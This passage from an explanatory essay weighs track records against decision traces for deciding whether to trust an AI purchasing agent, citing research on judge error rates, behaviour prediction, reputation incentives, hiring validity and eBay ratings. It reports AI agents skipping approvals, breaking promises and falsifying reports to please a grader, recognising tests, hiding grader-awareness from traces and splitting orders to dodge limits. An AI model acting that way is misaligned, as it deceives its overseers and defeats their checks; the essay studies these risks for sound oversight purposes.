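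Labelling errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent commits a breach in 1% of 10,000 decisions, and the labeller detects 90% of breaches (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of proper decisions (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 100 breaches and 198 of the 9,900 proper decisions, for a total of 288. The observed breach rate is therefore 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

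Such errors also make the difference between agents look smaller than it is. An agent with a true breach rate of 2% would have an observed rate of 3.76%, about 1.3 times the first agent's observed rate, even though its true rate is twice as high.

If the error rates are known, a standard formula reverses the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models:

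true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%.

The error rates are estimated from a sample that people have labelled, and a small sample leaves the correction very uncertain. If the labeller wrongly flagged 10 of 500 proper decisions, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% range runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The corrected breach rate would be 2% at the low end of that range, but at the high end the expected false alarms would exceed the total number of flags, and the formula would give a negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Reusing one set of human labels for several agents also assumes that the labeller makes the same errors on all of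 them.

The correction fails completely when a check reports zero whatever the true rate is, because no formula can recover the rate from that result. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the automatic checks on a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic gate failed none of the conversations.

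The cause was mostly poor design. A language model scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, but it had no category for skipped confirmations or errors in the customer's basket. In a set of 220 conversations, 114 of the model's written notes described these defects, and it scored 113 of them under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed test. Zhang and colleagues also found that the checks were worst at catching defects that show only across several messages, such as an order that no longer matches what the customer agreed to. Skipped confirmations are also defects of this kind, so the manufacturer should be wary of any labeller that sees one message at a time.

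### Bad process and bad results

Even perfect labels would not show whether the labelled behaviour leads to bad results. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Features to Actions*, using 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and an agent built on o4-mini. GPT-5 labelled each trace for six kinds of fault without seeing the outcome. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs where it lost track of the state of the task, for example by working from outdated constraints, and in 73.5% of the other runs. But it succeeded more often in runs with tool-use errors (70%) than in runs without them (56.7%).

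Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the tool errors were minor and recoverable, and that agents which made them may have been attempting more complex operations. The difference could also easily be due to chance, since the percentages work out to 14 successes in 20 runs with tool errors and 17 in 30 without. (That makes 31 successes in all, although the paper reports 28.) The gap between runs where the agent lost track and runs where it didn't is harder to attribute to chance, but a difficult task could cause both the confusion and the failure. In the AgentPex study, too, traces that broke more rules about what the agent may write tended to have worse outcomes, but the link was loose, with an AUROC of 0.68.

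A score that adds up every kind of fault could therefore mislead a buyer who cares only about results, because some faults are associated with failure while others may be harmless or even a by-product of attempting more ambitious work. The manufacturer would need to check whether orders with skipped confirmations go wrong more often than other large orders, but 12 skips are too few to tell.

Defenders of decision-level measurement reply that following rules can matter in its own right. An agent that releases a patient's medical records without consent wrongs the patient even if the walker arrives on time. The manufacturer requires approval for large orders partly so that an employee, rather than the agent, decides how to spend the company's money. If the aim is to predict whether an agent will follow rules, a skipped confirmation is useful evidence if it predicts more skipped confirmations,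 even if it doesn't predict bad purchases.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test is to predict how an agent will behave in use, and that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut may fail if its tools or surroundings change slightly. They are answering the view that "a win is a win" and that nobody should dictate how an agent reaches its goal.

Some rule breaches are not worth counting. AgentPex recorded 11 cases in which Claude did simple sums itself instead of calling the required calculator, including $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct. *Willful Disobedience* suggests that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are advice. Without that distinction, a breach rate can give the same weight to doing a correct sum without the calculator and failing to verify a customer.

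A breach may also reflect the situation more than the agent. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached the outcome and kept every rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Many of the earlier runs therefore failed because the model hadn't found a permitted route, though it could follow one. If the purchasing agent skipped confirmations because its instructions didn't explain whom to ask, a clearer prompt might remove most of the 3%, and the old rate would poorly predict its conduct under the new limit.

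## The case that past behaviour of either kind is not enough

The manufacturer's 960 correct orders and 12 skipped confirmations all date from six months when its agent could spend up to $500 without asking. Sceptics doubt that either figure is much use for predicting how the agent would behave with a $5,000 limit. The higher limit will put the agent in new situations and give anyone who controls it more to gain by cheating. An agent that followed the rules because it expected someone to check might also stop following them once nobody checks.

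### Identical histories, different choices

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a changed environment from its behaviour in the old one. They assume that the agent has a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relationships from which it can estimate the result of each choice, and that it always makes the choice with the best expected result. They also assume "grounding", which means that the world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every choice in the old environment. Finally, they assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has unlimited data on every choice, including those the agent seldom makes. A real buyer knows much less, so prediction is even harder.

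In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of patients have healthy blood pressure, and of these, half recover on A and all recover on B. Among the other patients, a third recover whichever treatment they get. B therefore cures 60% of patients overall and A cures 40%, so the agent prescribes B.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which gives them healthy blood pressure. B looks like the obvious choice, since it cured everyone whose blood pressure was already healthy. But patients whose blood pressure is healthy only because of the drug may respond differently, and the old data include no such patients. Two agents can therefore have different expectations about them:

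| | Recovery without the second drug | With it, in the first agent's model | With it, in the second agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In the first agent's model, B cures two-thirds of the patients whose blood pressure the drug corrects, and A cures none. In the second agent's model, A cures all of them and B cures none. Both models fit the old data exactly. An observer would have seen the two agents make the same choices with the same results, but the second agent would now switch to A.

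The main theorem gives the condition under which an observer can rule out such a switch. Let z be the new condition (here, healthy blood pressure for everyone), and let Y be 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. If the agent knows nothing about the individual case before it chooses, the observer can rule out a choice d* only when some other choice d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > 1 − P_d*(z, Y = 0)

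The left side is the share of old cases under d in which z already held and the result was good. This is the worst d could do after the change, which would happen if d failed in every case where z is new. The right side is the best d* could do, which would happen if d* succeeded in all of those cases. The full theorem adds terms for whatever the agent knows about the case. In the medical example, B's worst result is 0.4 and A's best is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A.

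The same calculation works for a purchasing agent. Suppose that employees have reviewed 40% of the orders from each supplier, and that the company now plans to stop reviewing them. Of the unreviewed orders, 90% of those from the regular supplier went right, as did 50% of those from a cheaper one. If no orders are reviewed, the regular supplier's success rate could be as low as 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the cheaper supplier's could be as high as 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the company can't rule out that the agent will switch to the cheaper supplier. If employees had reviewed only 20% of orders, the two figures would be 0.72 and 0.60, and the company could rule out a switch. It can do so only when more than about 71% of past orders were unreviewed, so the old data are enough only if the new condition was already common.

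Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows which part of the environment will change but nothing about how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. Prediction also gets harder if the agent is maximising something slightly different from what the observer thinks. If the observer of the medical AI knows exactly what it is maximising, they can conclude that it can't expect B's recovery rate to be more than 0.4 below A's. If the agent has its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy, that limit rises to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's idea of health relates to recovery, the limit is 1, the largest difference possible between two rates.

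The theorem applies to decision traces too, because it already assumes that the observer knows every decision and its circumstances. The agent's written reasoning might reveal which world model it has, but only if that reasoning reflects how the agent actually decides.

The reply is that the theorem concerns certainty, and a buyer can manage with less. The second agent is right only if a treatment that cured everyone with naturally healthy blood pressure would cure no one whose blood pressure a drug had corrected. That is possible, but a forecaster could reasonably consider it unlikely. Bellot and colleagues also prove that data from additional environments narrow the range of possible choices. The manufacturer could try the new limit in one department for a month, with a clerk who can cancel orders before they ship. The trial would help with changes the company has thought of, such as larger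 orders and fewer reviews, but not with changes it hasn't anticipated.

### When cheating pays

A trial is also less useful if the agent's owner has a reason to behave well until more money is at stake. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this as a repeated choice. An agent handles business worth v, which grows with its rating and the length of its record. In every period, it can stay honest and earn a fee, or keep part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

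Let f be the fee as a share of v, θ the share that a cheat can keep, and κ the cost of getting back into business afterwards. A discount factor β gives the value today of a dollar earned next period. The model is easiest to solve when reputation changes so slowly that v is effectively constant. Honesty is then worth

f·v + β·f·v + β²·f·v + … = f·v / (1 − β)

and cheating is worth

θ·v − κ + the value of business after the restart

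In one of their simulations, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7 and β is 0.9. If a perfect reputation brings in $10,000 of business a month, the re-entry cost is $500 and a restarted agent gets $100 of business a month. Its honest earnings after the restart are worth only $54 today. Honesty is worth 0.6v, and cheating is worth 0.7v − $446.

With $2,000 of business a month, honesty is worth $1,200 to the agent and cheating $954, so it stays honest. With $8,000 a month, honesty is worth $4,800 and cheating $5,154, so it cheats. The agent would start cheating once its reputation brought it more than $4,460 of business a month, and until then both its track record and its traces could be spotless.

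For a more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v. This is more than cheating brings at any volume, and a better reputation gives the agent more reason to protect it. In general, when there is no deposit to lose, temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than f / (1 − β). An owner who plans to retire an agent next month puts little value on its future fees, so the agent's last weeks of work may be riskier than its record suggests.

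If getting back into business costs nothing, cheating is profitable at every volume in this example. But the penalty depends on how much reputation the cheat loses, and it can lose more by starting again under a new name than by keeping its old one. Suppose that each new job has a weight of 1% in an agent's rating. An agent rated 0.95 that steals from a customer and is scored zero for the job still has a rating of 0.94 and a long record. If it had to start again under a new name, it would lose both. In the simulations by Gatta and colleagues, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the market forced cheats to start again than when they could keep their old identity.

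In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population of strangers who meet at random, can cheat one another and can change their names. If everyone trusted newcomers, cheats would return under new names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have established a reputation. This penalises honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in their model achieves much more cooperation. The imaginary failures in the Beta formula have a similar effect, since a new agent must complete a number of jobs before it can outrank an established one.

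They also considered entry fees, which would let people trust newcomers but would keep out those with little to gain from taking part. They proposed a free pseudonym that each person could obtain only once, so that nobody could replace a ruined name.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats is a more direct remedy. In the example, suppose the agent must deposit 10% of the value of its business, and tying up this money costs it 3% of the deposit each month. The turning point then rises from $4,460 to about $15,000 a month, more than even a perfect reputation would bring in. But Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit makes good work less profitable for honest agents, so they put less effort into it.

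The incentive argument is strongest for anonymous markets, such as the blockchain registry that Xiong and colleagues examined, where a new account costs very little. It is weaker for the manufacturer, which knows its vendor's name and can sue. The model also assumes that the agent maximises its lifetime income, and Gatta and colleagues did not test it on real agents. Future fees may not motivate a language model, although they probably motivate its owner. A deposit also would not deter an agent that breaks rules for reasons unrelated to money.

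### Good behaviour for the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores what a language model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, rather than what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

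When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so neither their results nor their decisions distinguish them. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed.

Researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader favoured one thing and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on versions with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how any AI model had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers could have put the same information in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

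A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it because it believed users liked it too. If the documents state that users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite, that belief can no longer explain why the model adopts the style.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A buyer who had watched the late version only when it expected a reward for honesty would have badly underestimated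 how often it would break the promise when it expected a reward for finishing the task.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. On one question of coding style, an open-weight OpenAI model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After another research group trained the model to cheat on coding tests, it shifted by 86 points.

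Traces revealed only part of this tendency. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of runs but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Awareness of a grader may not appear in the trace at all. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. If future models learn to control what their reasoning shows, traces could reveal even less, though the manufacturer could still count orders without approval.

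The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and safety training might have changed them. The extra training on fictional documents may also have altered the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which may detect an implanted belief. A buyer usually can't retrain a vendor's model to find out why it behaves well.

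A clean record may also reflect what an agent is unable to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk of misalignment, meaning that the company's models have harmful aims or habits their developers did not intend. It argues, partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models, that severe, undetected misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists two reasons for caution that apply to this track-record argument. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

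Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

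An agent's inability to do harm is good evidence of safety for as long as it lasts. If the purchasing agent has never paid a fraudster because it has no access to the payment system, its record supports trusting it only while it lacks that access. The manufacturer can also deliberately keep the agent unable to do some things. Software that blocked unapproved orders above the limit would make the agent's willingness to ask for approval much less important, though it wouldn't stop the agent from splitting one large purchase into several small ones.

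### Inspections and unannounced tests

Inspecting orders at random is one way to deal with behaviour aimed at the assessor. If the agent can't tell which orders an inspector will examine, the inspected ones are a fair sample of its conduct, whatever its motives. Suppose the manufacturer had no automatic check for skipped confirmations and examined a random 5% of orders in full. It would have had a 46% chance of catching at least one of the 12 skips. With a random 20%, the chance would have been 93%.

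Inspection also makes cheating less profitable. In the version of Gatta and colleagues' model without a deposit, if inspectors check 5% of orders before any money leaves and always recognise a theft, the share that a cheat can expect to keep falls from 70% to 66.5%. The monthly volume above which cheating is more profitable than honesty then rises from $4,460 to about $6,900. Checking 20% of orders reduces the share to 56%, which makes honesty more profitable at every volume.

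Random inspection doesn't protect against a single ruinous order, because inspecting 5% of orders would miss it 19 times out of 20. It also doesn't show how the agent would behave without inspections. A reward-seeking agent that believes an inspector may look at any order could behave well for years, which is fine for the manufacturer as long as the inspections continue. If the manufacturer later cancels them to save money, it can no longer rely on the record the agent built up while they were in place.

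Another reply is to test the agent without telling it which jobs are tests. The manufacturer could replay real orders with small changes, such as an altered invoice or a manager who is slow to approve a purchase. This is safer than waiting for such cases to arise, and it produces evidence about situations that are rare in ordinary work.

But models sometimes recognise a test even when it isn't labelled as one. In some of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. A company also can't stage situations it hasn't thought of, and some situations are hard to stage convincingly, such as a fraudster spending weeks winning the agent's trust.

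### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Even a fair sample may be too small to include the behaviour that matters most. By the rule of three, 1,000 orders without a serious incident are still compatible with a rate of one in 333. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to get more information from the same number of tests by estimating the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful response, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing harm and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly both look safe in a single trial, although the first is far more dangerous.

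A tester can calculate the probability that a prompt will produce a particular piece of text from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. For a broader kind of behaviour, the tester has to sample many responses. Jones and colleagues then measured how the highest probability in a set of prompts, p, grows with the size of the set. They converted it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises in roughly a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts increases. They extended the line to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce the behaviour.

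Suppose that the riskiest of 100 replayed purchase orders has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a forbidden payment, and that the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A tenfold increase in orders has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, every further tenfold increase reduces it by another third:

| Number of orders | Size of the exponent | Highest chance of a forbidden payment |
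|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 6.5% |

The manufacturer places 2,000 orders a year and would take five years to place 10,000, so it might accept this risk. A vendor whose customers place a million orders a year probably shouldn't accept it, even though a test of 1,000 orders would almost certainly have produced no forbidden payment.

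Jones and colleagues reported that such forecasts could predict several kinds of undesirable behaviour, including power-seeking actions, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method is harder to apply to agents, because a forbidden payment may depend on a long series of steps. Estimating a one-in-10,000 chance of such a payment by replaying the same order would require tens of thousands of attempts.

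The forecast also assumes that future orders will resemble the tested ones. Raising the limit to $5,000 may bring in new kinds of purchases, and a fraudster would look for the most dangerous request rather than send a typical one. If the agent recognises a replay as a test, the measured probabilities describe only its behaviour in tests, and extrapolating them to a million orders doesn't correct that.

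## What hiring research and online marketplaces show

Employers and online shoppers also use past conduct to decide whom to trust. Psychologists have compared employers' forecasts with employees' later performance for more than a century, and economists have done similar work with millions of eBay sales. Neither group has made quite the comparison between outcomes and step-by-step traces that the purchasing department needs, but both have tested evidence roughly like each.

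### Signs and samples

In 1968, the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell divided the evidence about job applicants into signs and samples. A sign is a clue to a general disposition, such as a high score on a personality questionnaire. A sample is a piece of the behaviour the job requires, such as a page of translation from someone who wants to be a translator. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they advised employers to search an applicant's work history for specific examples of the required behaviour and, if there were none, to use a work sample or simulation.

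By this standard, the manufacturer's 960 correct orders and 12 skipped confirmations are both samples, as long as the agent's job stays the same. A vendor's claim that its model does well on mathematics tests is a sign.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare validity coefficients for the usual hiring methods. The criterion is overall job performance, often as a supervisor rates it. Their estimates are mostly lower than those that Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, had made standard:

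| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Value that 90% of settings should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

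In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, often in the form "tell me about a time when…". Biodata questionnaires cover an applicant's past, and empirically keyed ones give weight to the answers that correlated with good performance among earlier employees.

Even the best of these methods is often wrong. If interview scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a coefficient of 0.42 means that the applicant with the higher interview score becomes the better employee in about 64% of pairs. For years of experience, the figure is 52%.

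Sackett and colleagues conclude that measures built around a specific job tend to predict better than general ones, which favours samples over signs. The margin is sometimes small. Work samples lead cognitive ability tests by only 0.02 in the table, although a newer analysis they cite, covering 113 studies from this century, lowers the figure for ability to 0.23.

The validity of structured interviews also varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, and Sackett and colleagues suspect that careless design explains some of the poor results. Biodata has a lower average validity, but a cautious employer might prefer it because the low end of its range is higher. Similarly, a trace score that worked for another company may not work as well for the manufacturer's own orders.

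### Why the estimates fell

An employer can compare interview scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired those with the best scores, their scores will be similar, so the correlation between score and performance will be lower than it would have been among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and correct for it by adjusting the correlation upwards.

The size of the correction depends on how the employer chose whom to hire. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, give the example of an employer that hires the top half of applicants on the test being evaluated. Scores among those hired are only 60% as spread out as scores among all applicants, so the correction factor is 1.67, which would raise an observed correlation of 0.20 to about 0.32.

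But about 80% of validity studies test current employees, who were hired on some other basis. If that basis correlates with the test at 0.5 or less and the employer hired more than a tenth of applicants, the spread of test scores among employees is at least 90% of the spread among applicants, so the correction should usually be under 10%. Earlier reviews applied large corrections from studies of applicants to studies of current employees as well. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for one.

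Critics of Sackett and colleagues think they now correct too little for range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth identified conditions in which it matters among current employees. Sackett and colleagues reply that those conditions require a correlation above 0.70 and an employer that hires no more than one applicant in ten, which they consider implausible as an average. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for intelligence even when they don't test it, because it affects schooling and interviews. People also drift into jobs that suit their abilities. Either process would make the people in one occupation more alike than applicants are. Kulikowski also objects that the 1998 figure for ability applied to jobs of medium complexity, whereas the revised one mixes simple and complex jobs.

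These objections to the new figure for cognitive ability are reasonable, but they matter less for the choice between signs and samples. In the 1998 estimates, work samples also came first, structured interviews tied with ability tests, and years of experience ranked far lower.

Range restriction could also affect studies of AI agents. Suppose a marketplace lists only agents that never skipped a confirmation in its entrance test. Among the listed agents, the test result can't predict anything, because they all got the same result. That doesn't make the test useless, since it may have kept the worst agents out.

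### Using several predictors

Employers rarely rely on one method, and combinations predict performance considerably better. With the revised figures, Sackett and colleagues calculate a validity of 0.61 for the best weighting of six predictors: structured interviews, biodata, integrity tests, cognitive ability, conscientiousness and tests of judgement in work situations. The older figures gave 0.66. Leaving out cognitive ability now lowers validity by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 before. In the 1998 review, cognitive ability combined with a work sample reached 0.63, and combined with an integrity test it reached 0.65.

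Researchers calculate these composites from average correlations, so a real employer with its own scoring would probably do somewhat worse. The reason they help is general, though. If two predictors each have validity r and correlate with each other at c, the best combination has a validity of

r × √(2 / (1 + c))

Two predictors that each have a validity of 0.40 have a combined validity of 0.57 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.42 if they correlate at 0.8, which makes the second hardly worth collecting. Adding a trace score to a track record would therefore help most if agents with good results often had poor habits and agents with poor results often had good ones.

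### A résumé and a record

Years of experience come last in the table, which seems to contradict the idea that past performance predicts future performance. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) covered 81 samples of workers. In the 44 samples that included job performance, with 11,785 people, the correlation between experience before hiring and performance was 0.06. The correlation with staff turnover was zero. Counting only experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the figure for performance to just 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people first started a job, but few studies covered this.

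This may be because the studies measured the amount, length or type of people's experience rather than how well they had done. Someone can be a mediocre buyer for ten years. Similarly, a vendor that advertises two million completed purchases is only showing how much experience its agent has.

Measured performance carries over much better. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of employees' performance, estimates the correlation between measurements one year apart at 0.67 to 0.85, depending on the job and the measure. Correlations fall as the interval grows but level off above zero, so some of the difference between good and bad performers seems to last.

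Stability here refers to performance itself, excluding measurement error. That error can be large, as test-retest reliability ranges from 0.83 for subjective ratings in simple jobs to 0.50 for objective measures in complex ones. If a job had a reliability of 0.50 and a stability of 0.67, one year's raw results would correlate with the next year's at about 0.34. Objective results may be less repeatable because luck affects them more, but subjective ratings may also look more reliable because supervisors repeat their old opinions.

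The contrast between 0.06 and 0.67–0.85 overstates the advantage of a measured record. The experience studies follow people to a new employer, while the stability figures compare one performance measure with another and allow for measurement error. A salesperson with excellent figures might still do badly at another company, but a measured record is clearly useful for someone who stays in the same job. The manufacturer has such a record for orders up to $500. For larger orders, its record is of a slightly different job, in which the agent was supposed to stop and ask.

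A record of daily work also has an advantage over a staged test because it shows typical performance over a long period, which is usually what an employer cares about. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this from maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest. In the US Army's Project A in the 1980s, soldiers carried out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer checked off each step. Most soldiers presumably did their best for the observer, so the test would not have measured their typical performance.

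### Counting the silent buyers

eBay gives each seller a "percent positive" score, which is the share of its ratings that are positive. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the average was 99.3% and that a score of 98% put a seller near the bottom tenth. Buyers were less happy than this suggests. Of the 44 million sales on the US site in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback, but more than 1% led to a formal dispute, which takes far more effort.

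About 35% of buyers left no rating. Some disappointed buyers may have kept quiet because sellers had harassed buyers over bad ratings and sued at least one. Nosko and Tadelis therefore calculated each seller's "effective percent positive" by dividing the number of positive ratings by total sales. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but the first made 120 sales and the second 150. Both have an official score of 99%, but their effective percent positive is 82.5% and 66%, respectively. Across all sellers, effective percent positive averaged 64% and had a correlation of only 0.2 with the official score.

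Nosko and Tadelis tested whether the corrected score predicted buyers' behavior by following 935,326 people who had joined eBay in 2011. Those who bought from a seller in the top quarter of corrected scores were about four percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from a seller in the bottom quarter. After controlling for the corrected score, buyers whose seller had a higher official score were slightly less likely to return to eBay. Nosko and Tadelis attribute this to differences in who buys from whom, as cautious buyers who don't plan to return may insist on a perfect score.

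They also ran an experiment, which deals with that problem. For almost three weeks from 14 December 2011, eBay's search results ranked sellers with good corrected scores higher for a random 10% of US traffic. Buyers couldn't see the scores. The intervention was weak, and the average score of the sellers people bought from rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%. The share of users who bought again within 180 days rose from 61.55% to 61.85%. Adjusting for users' earlier activity cut the difference to about 0.1 percentage points, which was still statistically significant. Users in the experimental group were no less likely to buy something during the experiment.

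The correction made the track record more informative by changing what counted as a success, but it still used only outcomes and no information about how sellers handled their orders. The manufacturer could correct its rating of 4.6 out of 5 in the same way, since that rating leaves out employees who received the wrong toner and placed another order themselves. Nosko and Tadelis advise against publishing the corrected score because sellers would pester buyers who hadn't left a rating.

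### Reading the messages

Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis, in *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, used something closer to a trace, the messages buyers sent to sellers after paying. They sampled US buyers who made purchases in June 2011 and searched their messages for words such as "annoyed" and "damaged". About 85% of purchases led to no message, and 4% of those ended in a poor experience, meaning a claim, a payment reversal or a bad rating. The share was 13% after a neutral message and over a third after a negative one. Together with other facts about the purchase, the messages predicted poor experiences with an AUROC of 0.8, but this was largely detection of problems that had already begun.

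For forecasting, they scored each seller by the share of its sales in the previous year that had drawn a negative message. Buying from a seller one standard deviation worse than average on this score raised the chance that the buyer would make no purchase in the following year by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 8%. A one-standard-deviation difference in Nosko and Tadelis's corrected score had an effect of the same size. The two scores weren't highly correlated, and each predicted which buyers would stop purchasing when the other was held constant.

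Of the eBay evidence, this comes closest to supporting the use of both track records and decision traces. A crude word search of existing messages added information to a track record that researchers had already improved. But the messages record the buyer's reaction and only indirectly what the seller did, so they fall somewhere between an outcome and a trace. They also predicted whether buyers would leave more robustly than whether a seller would cause further poor experiences.

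### A badge for good behaviour

In February 2016, eBay changed the basis of its Top Rated Seller badge from outcomes to sellers' behaviour. The badge had depended largely on buyers' ratings and claims, which could penalise a seller for a courier's mistake. eBay then counted cancellations by the seller, late shipments according to tracking data, and claims that the seller failed to resolve and eBay found to be the seller's fault.

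Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, followed 380,978 sellers through the change. Within six months, sellers had improved on the behaviour that the badge now measured. Those just below the new threshold improved much more than those just above it, a sign that many were aiming only to qualify for the badge. But there was no systematic change in the share of goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, or in the share of positive ratings.

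The version published in 2025 adds that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in markets where the behavioural data correlated more closely with buyers' reports. In an interview with Sifat and Alam (*When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, 2026), the researchers advise platforms to watch for declining quality in whatever the badge doesn't measure.

The badge changed sellers' behaviour as well as measuring it, so this wasn't a clean comparison of two predictors. But it suggests how a breach rate could fail as a condition for a higher spending limit. If the vendor knows that the manufacturer tolerates skipped confirmations in up to 1% of large orders, it may tune the agent to meet that threshold and neglect everything else.

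### How many sales reveal a seller

*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) is more encouraging about track records. In its model, after 25 sales a buyer can tell a high-quality seller from a low-quality one with more than 95% accuracy, even though disappointed buyers often leave no feedback.

In the model, each seller is permanently either high-quality or low-quality. Hui, Klein and Stahl surveyed 1,000 online shoppers to get the main inputs. On average, the shoppers thought that 69% of new sellers were high-quality, and they put the chance of a good experience at 88% with a high-quality seller and 49% with a low-quality one. By Bayes' rule, one good experience raises a buyer's estimate of the chance that a new seller is high-quality from 69% to about 80%, and one bad experience lowers it to about 34%.

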